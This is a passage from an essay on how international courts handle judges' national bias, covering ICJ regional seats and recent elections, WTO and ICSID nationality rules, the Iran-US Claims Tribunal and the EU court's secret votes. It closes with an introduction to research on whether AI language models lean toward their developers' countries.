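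The double election dates from 1920, when the great powers dominated the Council of the League of Nations and the smaller states had a majority in its Assembly. Oyarzabal records that Lord Phillimore told the committee of jurists that a court without judges from the great powers would lack "back bone". Adachi argued similarly. Phillimore also accepted that the list of great powers could change.

### Seats by custom

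States apply Article 9 by allotting a number of seats to each of the five regional groups of UN members, which are also used to share out posts across the organisation. The groups took shape during the Cold War, when the Western group represented the capitalist countries and the Eastern European group the Soviet bloc. By custom, ICJ seats are divided among the groups in the same way as those on the Security Council, which also has fifteen members. The table compares this customary distribution with the actual bench and a redistribution that Oyarzabal proposes.

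| Regional group | Custom | Bench since 2018 | Bench from February 2027 | Oyarzabal's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Western Europe and others | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Rotating among regions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Also by custom, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) expected to have a judge, and that seat counted towards its region's share. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, points out that no text backed this expectation. The "others" in the Western group include the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so France, the United Kingdom and the United States held three of the group's five customary seats and the remaining members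 shared two.

The regional shares of seats have changed with UN membership. Africa had one judge in 1946 and three by 1970, after decolonisation, while Latin America went from four to two. Within each region, seats do not rotate evenly among countries. Japan has had a judge on the court continuously since 1976, and Poland had one from 1946 to 1993. When Oyarzabal wrote, 144 of the 193 UN members had never had a national elected to the ICJ. Nationals of Kenya and Singapore have since been elected.

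When a judge dies or resigns, the seat usually stays in the same region. Drawing on a survey by Facundo Pérez Aznar, Oyarzabal lists sixteen elections to fill such vacancies, none of them for a permanent member's seat. In nine, the new judge had the same nationality as the old one. In six others, the seat went to another country in the same region. In the remaining election, in 1965, a Lebanese judge replaced an Egyptian, which moved the seat to another region but kept it in the Arab world. Both seats filled this way in 2025 stayed in their regions, with a Jordanian replacing a Lebanese judge and a Kenyan replacing a Somali. All four candidates for the Somali judge's seat were African, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Elects Phoebe Okowa of Kenya to International Court of Justice*.

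### Permanent members without a judge

China had no judge on the International Court of Justice between 1967 and 1985. The Nationalist government in Taiwan held China's UN seat until 1971, when Beijing took it over, and Beijing then went another fourteen years without a judge. The custom of having a judge from each permanent member of the Security Council therefore already had an exception.

In November 2017, Britain became the first permanent member to lose a seat in a contested election. Its judge, Christopher Greenwood, was standing for a second full term, and there were five candidates for five seats until India nominated Dalveer Bhandari late in the campaign. The Council preferred Greenwood and the Assembly preferred Bhandari, and after repeated ballots Britain withdrew. *Selecting candidates to the bench of the World Court* (Polonskaya, 2020) quotes the minister Lord Ahmad, who later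 told a parliamentary committee that Britain had pledges from all but 20 members of the Assembly but received 147 votes in the first round. Some 26 governments had apparently promised a vote they did not cast, and because the ballot was secret they could not be identified.

Oyarzabal lists three explanations for Greenwood's failure to win re-election to the ICJ, two of which concern Britain rather than Greenwood himself. Britain had voted to leave the European Union, which weakened its neighbours' solidarity with it. It was also resisting an African-backed request for an ICJ opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, which it had separated from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent. Some people blamed a memorandum that Greenwood wrote in 2002 supporting the legal case for invading Iraq, but it was already public when he first joined the Court.

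Russia lost its seat in 2023, when Kirill Gevorgian failed to win another term in the first regular election since the invasion of Ukraine (UN News, 2023). Permanent members had traditionally nominated one another's candidates and perhaps traded votes, and Oyarzabal thinks the war broke that solidarity. Bogdan Aurescu of Romania won the seat, so it stayed in its region, whereas Britain's seat had passed to the Asia-Pacific group in 2017. Both defeats broke the custom that each permanent member has a judge on the court, but only Britain's changed the regional distribution of seats.

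### The election of 3 November 2026

The five terms that end in February 2027 belong to judges from France, India, Jordan, Kenya and Brazil. By custom, one seat was therefore due to the Western group, two to Asia and the Pacific, one to Africa and one to Latin America. Britain nominated Dapo Akande, although the only Western seat open was France's. EJIL: Talk! pointed out that if France kept its seat, Akande could win only by taking a seat from another region.

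Nine candidates stood. The first round went as follows, with majorities in bold.

| Candidate | Assembly (97 needed) | Council (8 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Rena Lee, Singapore | **151** | **13** |
| François Alabrune, France | **146** | **13** |
| Dapo Akande, United Kingdom | **129** | **11** |
| Phoebe Okowa, Kenya | **117** | 6 |
| Mahmoud Hmoud, Jordan | **106** | **10** |
| Jin-Hyun Paik, South Korea | 92 | 7 |
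| Charles Jalloh, Sierra Leone | 82 | 5 |
| Marcelo Vázquez-Bermúdez, Ecuador | 73 | **9** |
| Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, Peru | 5 | 0 |

The General Assembly and the Security Council each chose five candidates. They agreed on Lee, Alabrune, Akande and Hmoud, who were elected, but for the last seat the Assembly chose Okowa and the Council chose Vázquez-Bermúdez.

The ballots are secret, but the totals show a little about how states combined their five votes. EJIL: Talk! calculates that at least eight of the fifteen Council members must have voted for both Lee and Hmoud, and that at least 79 of the 191 states with valid ballots in the Assembly chose two or more of the three Asian candidates. The two Europeans, Akande and Alabrune, received 275 Assembly votes between them, so at least 84 states voted for both (275 − 191), even though custom allowed the Western group only one seat. At least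 nine Council members did the same (24 − 15).

With one seat left, each voter had a single vote, and support for Vázquez-Bermúdez in the Council fell from nine to three. Many members had evidently been willing to include him among five names, but he was not their first choice. Okowa and Jalloh together took ten of the Council's fifteen votes, which suggests that the Council was ready to elect another African but had not decided which one. In the Assembly, Okowa led with 89 votes by EJIL: Talk!'s count, or 87 according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), short of the 97 she needed. A year earlier, she had beaten Jalloh by 8 votes to 7 in the Council and 106 to 79 in the Assembly, as the United Nations reported.

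Jalloh, Paik and Vázquez-Bermúdez then withdrew. Sierra Leone's envoy explained the decision to the Assembly by saying, "Saving Africa's seat matters more than any one national candidate". That reason is hard to reconcile with Article 2, which makes nationality irrelevant. Only Okowa and Ibáñez Carranza remained, and the Council elected Okowa by 13 votes to none.

Britain will thus return to the Court in February 2027 after nine years, and four of the five permanent members will have a judge. Latin America will have less representation as a result. Brazil will be without a judge for the first time since 2003, and Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo of Mexico will be the only judge from a region of 33 states. A Latin American candidate stayed on the ballot to the end but received no votes in the Council. In *CIJ elige nuevos jueces y ninguno es latino*, written for a Colombian newspaper, Cárdenas (2026)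 asks what Colombia and the region should do now.

### What a mixed bench does to bias

Spreading seats among regions and legal systems lets judges' opposing biases offset each other. In the earlier example, fourteen non-party judges who each favoured State A 55% of the time gave it a 64% chance of winning. If seven of them instead leaned equally far towards State B, each side would win half the time, although every judge would be as biased as before. The result would be fair only because equal numbers leaned each way, so losing one judge to illness would make it slightly unfair. With nine judges leaning towards A and five towards B, A's chance would be about 54%.

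Balance also requires equal numbers of judges on each side of the particular dispute, so a bench that is balanced for one dispute can be lopsided for the next. From February 2027, barring resignations, the judges will come from Australia, China, France, Germany, Japan, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Romania, Singapore, Slovakia, South Africa, Uganda, the United Kingdom and the United States. How balanced that bench is will depend on how each dispute divides these countries.

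| Group of states | Judges out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Western regional group | 5 |
| NATO | 6 |
| Western group plus EU members in the Eastern European group | 7 |
| States with nuclear weapons | 4 |
| Africa, Asia and Latin America | 8 |
| Common-law countries | 6, or 7 with South Africa, whose law is mixed |

The third row counts "Western" judges by the method Oyarzabal used to find six in 2024. If the main division on the Court is between pro-Western and anti-Western positions, as Dyevre's estimates suggest, these seven judges are one short of a majority, not counting the Japanese judge, who might side with them. A dispute over nuclear weapons, like the Marshall Islands' case, would divide the judges differently. The new bench will have only four judges from nuclear states, because India and Russia will have none. The states that voted in November were hardly thinking of this, and no election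 could produce a bench balanced along all of these lines.

Some states are at a disadvantage under almost any division of seats. Oyarzabal cites Antonio Remiro Brotóns, who describes an unofficial "blacklist" of countries whose nationals cannot win for political reasons, with Iran and Israel as the main examples. Such a state can still choose a judge ad hoc when it is sued, but the distribution of seats does not give it an ally among the elected judges, and it may not have one by chance. The list is not fixed. It included South Africa until 2023, and in 2026 South Korea's candidate came within five votes of winning in the Assembly and one in the Council.

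### Regions as a stand-in for legal systems

The regional groups are an odd way to measure the representation of civilizations and legal systems that Article 9 calls for. The Eastern European group was meant to represent a socialist legal tradition, but 19 of its 23 members now belong to the EU or NATO or are candidates to join, and their law has moved towards that of Western Europe. Latin America's two seats customarily went to one Portuguese-speaking and one Spanish-speaking civil lawyer, though for some years a judge from Guyana or Jamaica, where the common law applies, held one of them. Malta votes with the West in elections to the Security Council and with Asia in elections to the International Law Commission, a UN body of experts that helps develop international law.

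Giving each region its share of seats does not guarantee a balance of legal systems. Africa's three seats used to go, broadly, to one Arab country in the north, one French-speaking civil-law country in the west, and one English-speaking common-law country in the east. From 2027 Uganda, Kenya and South Africa will hold them, so Africa will have its full share but no judge from its Arab or French-speaking countries. Islamic legal traditions have also lost representation. Oyarzabal counted two judges from Islamic states in 2024, and after the resignations of a Lebanese and a Somali judge, Hmoud of Jordan will be the only judge from an Arab country.

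Nationality is a weak guide to how a lawyer thinks, since so many ICJ judges have done postgraduate work in Britain, the United States or France. This shared training may narrow the differences that the spread of seats is supposed to balance, which is good for impartiality. But it also means that the judges' legal thinking varies less than their nationalities suggest, so few judges from any region would challenge an assumption common to law schools in those three countries.

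The elections also favour diplomats. Lee, Alabrune and Vázquez-Bermúdez were all ambassadors when they stood, and diplomats are well suited to campaigning in New York. Former diplomats on other courts have shown more national bias than their colleagues, and sharing seats among regions does not correct this, because every region can send a diplomat.

### Proposals for reform

Bolder reforms would need an amendment to the Statute, which two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify. The Global Governance Forum's *Final Revised Statute of The International Court of Justice* (2026) would give the Council's part in elections to a new Parliamentary Assembly and add "equitable gender and geographic representation" to Article 9. These changes are unlikely to happen soon because the permanent members would have to agree to give up their role in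 the process.

Oyarzabal proposes only steps that the General Assembly, the Secretary-General and governments could take under the present text. He would redistribute the seats on the model of the International Law Commission, whose 34 seats the Assembly divided among the regions in 1981, with two of them rotating. The last column of the table of regional seats shows the result for the ICJ. Latin America would regain a seat and some seats could rotate, but the plan still allocates seats by region and relies on that to balance legal systems. It also conflicts with the custom that permanent members of the Security Council have a judge on the court. If the Western group had three seats and France, Britain and the United States kept theirs, Germany, Italy, Australia and other Western states could have a judge only when the group held a rotating seat.

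He also wants the Assembly to discourage states from choosing a compatriot to replace a judge who dies or resigns. This practice gives judges a reason to resign early so that someone from their own country can take the seat. It also encourages people to see the seat as belonging to that country.

Since 2011, a committee at the International Criminal Court has vetted candidates for judge by interviewing them, checking their references and reporting to the states that vote. For the ICJ, Oyarzabal suggests that national groups send nominations straight to the Secretary-General, with a written account of each candidate's qualifications, and that candidates answer questions at public hearings. He also wants the groups to nominate more women, since only six of the Court's 115 judges had been women when he wrote. Larsson and colleagues describe a trade-off between representation and qualifications,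 but Oyarzabal thinks there need not be one, because every region has qualified lawyers.

Hearings would probably keep out weak candidates, but it is less clear that they would keep out partisan ones. Polonskaya, who makes no such proposal herself, treats the elections as part of a wider political struggle over what international law means. In her account, states use a candidate's characteristics to predict, and so to influence, the law that the Court will produce. On that view, a better procedure could not remove politics from the elections. A public hearing would give governments more information about candidates, and some would use it to find the one whose views are closest to their own.

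Oyarzabal's last proposal is that the fifteen members of the Security Council voluntarily abstain in the Assembly. Voting in both bodies lets them trade votes in each and even support different candidates. He thinks their abstention would not put the required majority of 97 at risk, but it might have done so in 2026, when Hmoud received 106 votes in the Assembly and ten in the Council. If those ten members also voted for him in the Assembly, their abstention would have left him with 96 votes, one short of the majority.

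### The case for leaving it alone

The present arrangement has adapted without being amended. Africa gained seats after decolonisation, and two permanent members of the Security Council lost theirs. The Assembly, where every state has one vote, has also become the stronger of the two electing bodies. Before 1967 the Assembly and the Council disagreed in seven elections, and the Council's candidate won as often as the Assembly's. In the six disagreements between 1987 and 2014 that Oyarzabal lists, the Assembly's choice prevailed five times, and it prevailed again in 2017, 2025 and 2026. A resolution that fixed each region's share would remove this flexibility, and the states that hold the seats now would have a large say in setting the shares.

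Defenders of the permanent members' seats also argue, as Phillimore did in his argument about "back bone", that powerful states will not respect a court on which they have no judge. The record gives this little support. China has had a judge since 1985 and has never been a party to a case. Russia and the Soviet Union have appeared nine times, always as the respondent. Of the five permanent members, only Britain accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and it did not withdraw that acceptance during its nine years without a judge.

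The evidence for smaller states is mixed. Latin American governments became the Court's most frequent users, with more than 20 cases, in the same decades that their region lost half its seats. Western European states brought 25 of the 46 cases between 1949 and 1978 but only 6 of the 52 between 1979 and 2005, although they had four judges throughout. Oyarzabal adds that countries that have never had a judge brought 93 of 162 cases, but these countries make up three quarters of the UN. The 49 that have had a judge brought about 1.4 cases each, against 0.6 for the others, and are twice as likely to have accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. Having a seat may give a government confidence in the Court, but it is at least as likely that governments already interested in the Court are the ones that campaign for seats.

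## Excluding nationals, adding neutrals and hiding votes

The ICJ lets judges from the disputing states sit and tries to offset one side's judge with the other's. Other bodies that decide cross-border disputes use different methods. The World Trade Organization (WTO) keeps citizens of the disputing states off its panels. The tribunal that Iran and the United States set up in 1981 has neutral judges as well as each side's own. The Court of Justice of the European Union lets judges sit regardless of nationality and keeps their individual votes secret.

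### Keeping nationals off the bench

A WTO panel, usually of three members, hears one government's complaint about another's trade measures. Article 8.3 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the agreement that governs these cases, bars citizens of the disputing governments from the panel unless the parties agree otherwise. The same rule applies to citizens of third parties, which are other governments that have joined the case because they have an interest in it. When a customs union such as the EU is a party, the rule covers citizens of all its member countries.

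WTO panels normally include no nationals of the parties. The WTO's staff propose panellists, and if the parties cannot agree on them, either one can ask the Director-General to choose. As a result, panellists normally do not owe their seats to one side alone.

The bar on nationals excludes only citizens of the parties, not people whose countries have close ties to them. In 1996 the United States and four Latin American countries complained about European rules that favoured bananas from former colonies. The panel's members came from Hong Kong, Australia and Switzerland. The Swiss member could sit, while a Dane could not have, although the EU was by far Switzerland's largest export market. The panel ruled against the European side, so nothing suggests that this trade relationship influenced the result, but the nationality rule would not have prevented such influence.

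Barring third parties' citizens partly deals with blocs, since states that care about a dispute often join it as third parties. But citizens of an ally that stays out of the case remain eligible, as do citizens of a country that merely resembles a party in wealth or legal tradition.

Unlike WTO panels, the WTO's Appellate Body did not exclude members from appeals involving their home states. Three of its seven members heard each appeal, and its working procedures gave members the chance to serve regardless of national origin. Eric Arias found home-state bias on the Appellate Body. Article 8.3 prevents this bias on panels by excluding the parties' nationals, unless the parties waive the rule.

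Investment tribunals have a weaker version of the rule. Under the 1965 ICSID Convention, a foreign investor can bring a claim against a government before arbitrators appointed for that case. Article 39 requires most of them to come from states other than the one being sued and the investor's own, unless the parties have agreed on every arbitrator. Tribunals usually have three members. Each side appoints one, and under the arbitration rules it needs the other side's consent to appoint a national of either state.

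Companies can have several nationalities at once, which makes this rule easy to satisfy. Philip Morris sued Uruguay in 2010 over its restrictions on cigarette packaging, relying on a treaty between Uruguay and Switzerland, where the lead claimant was based. The rule therefore applied to Swiss and Uruguayan arbitrators. Philip Morris, whose parent company is American, appointed an American, Gary Born. Uruguay won in 2016, and Born dissented on two points, both times in favour of Philip Morris. He may have been right about both, and an arbitrator of another nationality might have written the same opinion.

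His dissent fits a finding by Sergio Puig, which Larsson and colleagues cite, that party-appointed arbitrators write 94% of the dissents in investment cases, and never against the interest of the party that appointed them. Parties tend to choose arbitrators whose views suit them, so this figure doesn't show whether being appointed also makes arbitrators favour the party that chose them. Puig and Anton Strezhnev tested this in an experiment and found that arbitrators lean towards the side that appointed them more than the choice explains. If so, replacing a national with a foreigner removes only part of the bias, which may be one reason why judges ad hoc at the ICJ still back the states that choose them, even though most are now foreigners.

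Evidence on whether arbitrators favour similar countries is mixed. Michael Waibel and Yanhui Wu found that arbitrators from developing countries were significantly less likely to accept jurisdiction over a claim or to hold the government liable. They suggest that these arbitrators know more about the conditions that governments of developing countries face. An earlier study of 47 cases found that the development status of the presiding arbitrator's country made no significant difference to the sum awarded, and a later study of 421 cases had mixed results. If Waibel and Wu are right, excluding nationals does not remove this bias, because a Peruvian may still judge a claim against Bolivia.

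The Statute of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea provides for three-member chambers to hear disputes about the deep seabed. Each party appoints one member and both agree on the third, but no member may be a national of a party or in its service. As at the WTO, the drawback is that the bench may have no member with inside knowledge of a party's law and politics.

### Neutral judges between two sides

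The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague came out of the hostage crisis at the American embassy in Tehran. In January 1981, with Algeria as intermediary, Iran agreed to free the hostages, and the United States agreed to unfreeze Iranian assets and end the lawsuits that Americans had brought against Iran in US courts. Those claims went to the new Tribunal. According to the Tribunal, each government appoints three of the nine members, and those six choose the other three from third countries. Most cases go by lot to one of three chambers, each with an American judge, an Iranian judge and a third-country judge who presides. All nine judges hear disputes between the two governments.

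If the six cannot agree on a neutral judge, either government can ask an outside appointing authority to pick one. The same authority decides requests to remove a judge.

A chamber needs two votes out of three to make an award. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that each party judge has a 90% chance of voting for their own side. They would then vote on opposite sides 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the neutral judge alone would decide those cases. At the ICJ, thirteen to fifteen judges share the neutral judge's role.

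A neutral judge also needs another judge's vote to reach a decision. In 1983 the American judge Howard Holtzmann reluctantly joined an interlocutory award of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal finding that Iran had expropriated American property. In an opinion published by the tribunal, he wrote that the award dated the taking far too late and contained many errors. Dissenting would have been easier, he explained, but the Iranian judge had already dissented, and without a second vote there could be no decision. An Iranian judge willing to accept a small award could presumably have used the same rule to bargain a large one down. By refusing almost every award, Iran's judges mostly gave up that chance and left the neutral judge to settle terms with the American.

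*A Data Analysis of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal's Jurisprudence* covers 581 decisions up to 2009. The American side won 167 of the final awards, and Iranian judges dissented from 150 of these, or 90%. Iran won 145, and American judges recorded 36 dissents, about 25%. American judges also recorded 40 dissents in awards their own side won, many because one of them, Holtzmann, thought claimants should recover more of their costs.

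The gap between 90% and 25% does not show that the American judges were much fairer. Americans brought 579 of the 670 cases, and any judge can reject a hopeless claim. Iran's judges also answered to a revolutionary government which, by one account, counted a case as lost if a single dollar went to the American party. Richard Mosk, an American member, wrote that they "may have been in a more delicate situation". Iran's judges stayed for under eight years on average, compared with more than fifteen for the Americans.

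With party judges this predictable, the outcome often depended on who presided. The American side did much better under some neutral judges than under others:

| Presiding judge | Country | Decisions | Won by the American side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagergren | Sweden | 78 | 77% |
| Böckstiegel | Germany | 89 | 76% |
| Mangård | Sweden | 64 | 72% |
| Virally | France | 49 | 71% |
| Skubiszewski | Poland | 30 | 70% |
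| Bellet | France | 27 | 63% |
| Riphagen | Netherlands | 21 | 62% |
| Briner | Switzerland | 88 | 58% |
| Arangio-Ruiz | Italy | 63 | 57% |
| Ruda | Argentina | 21 | 33% |
| Broms | Finland | 43 | 33% |

These figures exaggerate the differences between the judges. Early rulings that a claim could go ahead count as American wins, which raises the percentages of judges who presided in the first years. All 14 of Ruda's decisions for Iran were unanimous, as were 19 of Broms's 29, so the American judge agreed with those decisions. The American share of wins varied only from 58% to 66% across the three chambers, which received their cases by lot.

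Ten of the eleven neutral judges came from Europe, and nearly all came from Western countries. They had no tie to either party, but Iran could reasonably doubt whether West European judges were politically as close to its revolutionary government as to the United States. The Iranian judges wrote of "so-called 'neutral' arbitrators". Their complaint is weaker because Iran's own appointees had a say in choosing the neutral judges. Brice Clagett, a lawyer who wrote from the claimants' point of view, thought that Iran had chosen its candidates skilfully.

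### The assault on Judge Mangård

When neutral judges decide nearly everything, they also attract nearly all the pressure. Within months of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's first meeting, Iran tried to disqualify the Swedish judge Nils Mangård for alleged lack of neutrality. The Tribunal's *Re Judge N. Mangård* (1985) reports the resulting decision, dated 15 January 1982, on whether a state could remove an arbitrator unilaterally. Mangård stayed on the Tribunal and later sided with the Americans 72% of the time, slightly less often than his compatriot Gunnar Lagergren, the Tribunal's first president.

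In August 1983 the next target was Pierre Bellet, a former head of France's highest civil court. Shafeiei, the Iranian judge in Bellet's chamber, accused his fellow judges of illegal acts, lies and hypocrisy. He complained about what they had done in July while he was away and refused to sign the awards.

In April 1984 the full Tribunal ruled, over a fierce Iranian dissent, that it could hear claims against Iran by dual Iranian-American nationals. Iran's judges suspected that many of these claimants came from families close to the deposed Shah. On 3 September two of the Iranian judges assaulted Mangård on the steps of the Tribunal, and commentators often cite the April ruling as a reason for the attack.

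The Tribunal did almost no work for several months, until the two judges were replaced. A history co-written by Charles Brower, an American member of the Tribunal, calls their replacements "gentler sorts". The American government played down the trouble in public. Eight weeks after the attack, the White House (1984) told Congress that the Tribunal "continues to make some progress".

*The Iranian arbitrator who attacked a Swedish Claims Tribunal judge*, an archive note from William & Mary Libraries, covers press reports from August 1985. According to the reports, one attacker had just lost a presidential election and had told the Iranian government of his plan beforehand, hoping to boost his radical credentials. The note dates the attack to 6 September. If the reports are right, the attack was aimed at an audience in Iran as much as at Mangård, the Swedish judge.

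After the attack, the judges were slow to take up the claims of dual nationals, and many of these claims waited until the 1990s. The judges may have only wanted tensions to ease, but Iran still got a delay on the cases it most resented.

Brower describes a subtler pressure on neutral judges. Few people would be comfortable in a job that required them to keep "saying no" to the same party, so a neutral judge might give way a little on evidence or damages, where a decision could legitimately go either way. Mangård thought instead that neutral judges were applying stricter European standards of proof. The published awards don't show which of them was right. A judge who tries to look balanced may give each side something regardless of the merits, which would be a bias unrelated to the judge's nationality.

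Iran kept challenging neutral judges. After a challenge to Krzysztof Skubiszewski failed, it argued that it still had doubts about him and that he should stand aside. George Aldrich, another American member, suspected that verbal abuse from the Iranian side had driven Ruda to leave early.

The Tribunal still kept going, probably in large part because of money. A $1 billion fund, drawn from Iranian assets that the United States had frozen, paid successful American claimants, so Iran could not block payment by ignoring an award. By 1998 the Americans had received $2.14 billion, of which $495 million came from contested awards and the rest from settlements. Iran had won around $1 billion in claims and counter-claims.

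According to the data analysis, party judges may even have improved the Tribunal's reasoning, since neutral judges had to answer their objections. Awards with a dissent averaged 9,500 words, against 3,500 for unanimous ones, and were cited nearly twice as often in later awards. But hard cases tend to produce both dissents and long awards, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the dissenters contributed.

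### One judgment and no dissents

The Court of Justice of the European Union has one judge from each of the 27 member states, and governments can renew a judge's six-year term. The court issues a single judgment in each case and publishes no dissents or vote counts. The judgment names the judges who took part, but outsiders can't tell how each of them voted.

Under the Court's Statute, a party may not ask for a different bench because of a judge's nationality, or because no judge of its own nationality is sitting. Larsson and colleagues quote an identical clause for the EFTA Court, which serves Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The rule matters more there because a judge from each of the three states sits in every case. In a case against Norway, the Norwegian judge has one of the three votes, and the other side cannot object to the judge's nationality.

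During negotiations over the EU court's predecessor, set up under a 1951 treaty, a Belgian delegate warned that short renewable terms would make the judges dependent on ministers, but he lost the argument. The Dutch raised the possibility of allowing dissents, but the negotiators rejected it. France then proposed an advocate general, a member of the court who publishes a non-binding opinion on a case before the judges decide it. One French negotiator called this a sort of compensation for the ban on dissents.

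Secret voting partly addresses the Belgian delegate's worry. A government that loses a case cannot tell whether its own judge voted against it, so it cannot punish the judge for that vote. Secrecy should therefore reduce the career worries that seem to have influenced judges at Strasbourg, while still allowing judges to be reappointed.

Hiding votes does nothing about a judge who favours the home state out of attachment, or because the government chose someone loyal. It could even make this bias worse. If a judge at the European Court of Human Rights always backs the home government, colleagues and legal scholars can see it, but at the EU court only the other judges would know.

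EU judges seem to take nationality seriously in private. Larsson and colleagues report an informal norm that the judge from the state where a case arose should not be its judge-rapporteur, the member who prepares the case and drafts the judgment. The judge from that state may still sit and vote. In the years Voeten studied, the Strasbourg court took the opposite approach to choosing rapporteurs.

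The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Independence, Impartiality and the Prevention of Conflicts of Interest* describes safeguards at every stage of a member's career, including a code of conduct that also binds former members. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, asks what happens when members decide cases that affect the country whose government decides whether to reappoint them. It calls this question taboo in both academia and public debate.

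Academics have tried to get around the secrecy by measuring things other than votes. The Court decides most cases in chambers with changing members, which Michael Malecki used to test whether judges think alike. He found signs that they do not. Jens Frankenreiter studied citations and found that judges tended to cite judgments drafted by colleagues whose governments held similar views on European integration. Olof Larsson and Daniel Naurin compared the Court's rulings with the positions that governments had submitted in writing. The Court was more likely to side with a view that many governments shared, especially where they could overturn a ruling by majority vote.

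All three results suggest that politics influences the Court, but none measures whether judges favour their home states. In principle, a researcher could compare cases against a state that its own judge heard with similar cases that judge did not hear, but the difference would be hard to detect. If the other four judges in a chamber of five split two to two in 10% of cases, a national judge with the 40-point lean assumed earlier for Strasbourg would raise the government's success rate by only 4 points. If governments won about half of these cases, a researcher would need roughly 2,450 cases with the national judge and as many without to have an 80% chance of finding the effect. With published votes, the same lean would be obvious after a few dozen cases. Secrecy also means that a litigant who loses to a state by three votes to two, with that state's judge on the bench, never learns how close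 the vote was.

### Independence, accountability and transparency

The designs differ in how they handle a party's own judge, blocs and public scrutiny. The last row shows the ICJ for comparison.

| Design | The party's own judge | Blocs | Public scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO panels | Excluded unless the parties agree otherwise | Also excludes citizens of states that join the case | Members named, individual opinions anonymous |
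| ICSID tribunals | Nationals mostly excluded, but each side appoints an arbitrator | No rule | Dissents signed, but awards can stay confidential |
| Iran-US Claims Tribunal | Equal numbers on each side | Depends on who the neutral judges are | Dissents signed and published |
| EU court | May sit and vote, but by custom does not draft | One judge for every member state | No votes or dissents |
| ICJ | Sits, and the other side may add a judge | Seats shared among regions | Votes and opinions published |

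In 2017 the legal scholar Jeffrey Dunoff and the political scientist Mark Pollack argued that every international court faces a "judicial trilemma", in which it can fully achieve at most two of independence, accountability and transparency. Independence, in their sense, is judges' freedom to decide on the facts and the law. Accountability means checks on judges, above all the need to win reappointment, and transparency means that outsiders can identify each judge's position. If governments can see how a judge voted and also decide whether the judge keeps the job, they can punish the vote, so independence suffers. Hiding individual votes or limiting judges to a single term removes this threat.

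They based this on the design of four courts and on interviews with court officials and nineteen current and former judges. They claimed that judges with renewable terms and public votes face a systemic threat, not that these judges always give way. They accepted that the argument would not hold if judges did not care about reappointment.

Under this trilemma, the Strasbourg court has had independence and transparency since it moved to single terms, the EU court has independence and accountability, and the ICJ has accountability and transparency. Strasbourg is the best test because it ended reappointment but kept votes public. Judges' bias towards their home states then shrank, as the trilemma predicts.

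The ICJ fits this pattern less well. Its judges can seek another term and their votes are public, so they should be the most exposed to pressure. But they depend on a UN election rather than on one government, so the threat of losing their seats would encourage bloc voting more than home bias. Most party judges there are judges ad hoc, who have no term to renew, and they favour the state that appointed them at least as strongly as elected judges favour their own.

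Hidden votes failed to protect a judge at the WTO. Appellate Body members could serve a second four-year term, and their individual opinions were anonymous. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of the Korean member Seung Wha Chang, citing rulings in which he had taken part. It did not need to know how he had voted, because it objected to the three judges' joint decisions. Secrecy protects a judge best on a large or changing bench, such as the EU court's. But *Shaping the Bench* found that a judge's ideology affected reappointment even there, so governments evidently learn something about their judges without seeing their votes.

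*Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* (de Búrca, 2017) summarises several scholars' replies to Dunoff and Pollack. In the symposium, Helen Keller, then the Swiss judge at the European Court of Human Rights, and Severin Maier pointed out that independence also depends on judges' legal immunity. The International Criminal Court supports their point, since its judges normally serve a single term but have still faced American sanctions and Russian prison sentences.

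Long terms may also put judges at risk. Guim (2017), in *Judicial Trilemma Visits Latin American Judicial Politics*, argues that a government has little reason to attack a judge who will soon leave anyway, because the political damage to the government would outweigh the benefit. Against a judge with life tenure, the benefit may justify the damage. Ending reappointment can therefore protect judges from the threat of being denied another term but, if their terms are long enough, expose them to cruder attacks. This applies less to an international court, whose judges no single government can dismiss.

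Hernández found the trilemma too American and too selective, and suggested adding a fourth element, the collective authority of the court. The EU court's single judgment serves that authority well, because a losing government cannot quote its own judge against the ruling. A government also cannot cite its own judge's agreement when explaining an unpopular ruling at home.

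## Do AI models favour the country that built them?

An AI enforcer, a system that states would trust to judge whether each of them is keeping an international agreement, would have no nationality or career to protect, but a company in one country would have built it under that country's laws. The other states would want to know whether it favours that country. Researchers have begun to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for a national lean, which is a measurable tendency to favour one country's positions, whatever its cause. Most studies find some lean, but often not towards the developer's country. Several models from China and Russia have favoured Western positions. The clearest cases of models favouring their own country are Chinese models answering questions about China.

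### Where a lean can enter

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model can continue any text plausibly but converses poorly. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on sample answers, and then on ratings that people or other models give to its answers. Many developers also write rules for the assistant's behaviour and train it to follow them. Once the product is released, hidden instructions from the developer and separate filters can also change the answers.

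The training text, the people who rate answers and the developer's rules could each tilt a model towards a country. Some languages make up far more of the text than others, and governments write some of it. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites research in *Nature* that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training datasets and showed that extra pre-training on this material can shift a model's answers. Raters have their own opinions about Crimea or Taiwan, and a developer's rules may require the model to avoid both topics.

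National law can shape those rules. China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law and 2020 provisions on online content require companies to filter content and penalise those that do not, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. A filter in a company's app affects only that app's users, but a restriction trained into the model also affects people who use the model elsewhere. The study cites evidence that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, avoided politically charged questions in several languages, and that models trained on R1's answers did the same.

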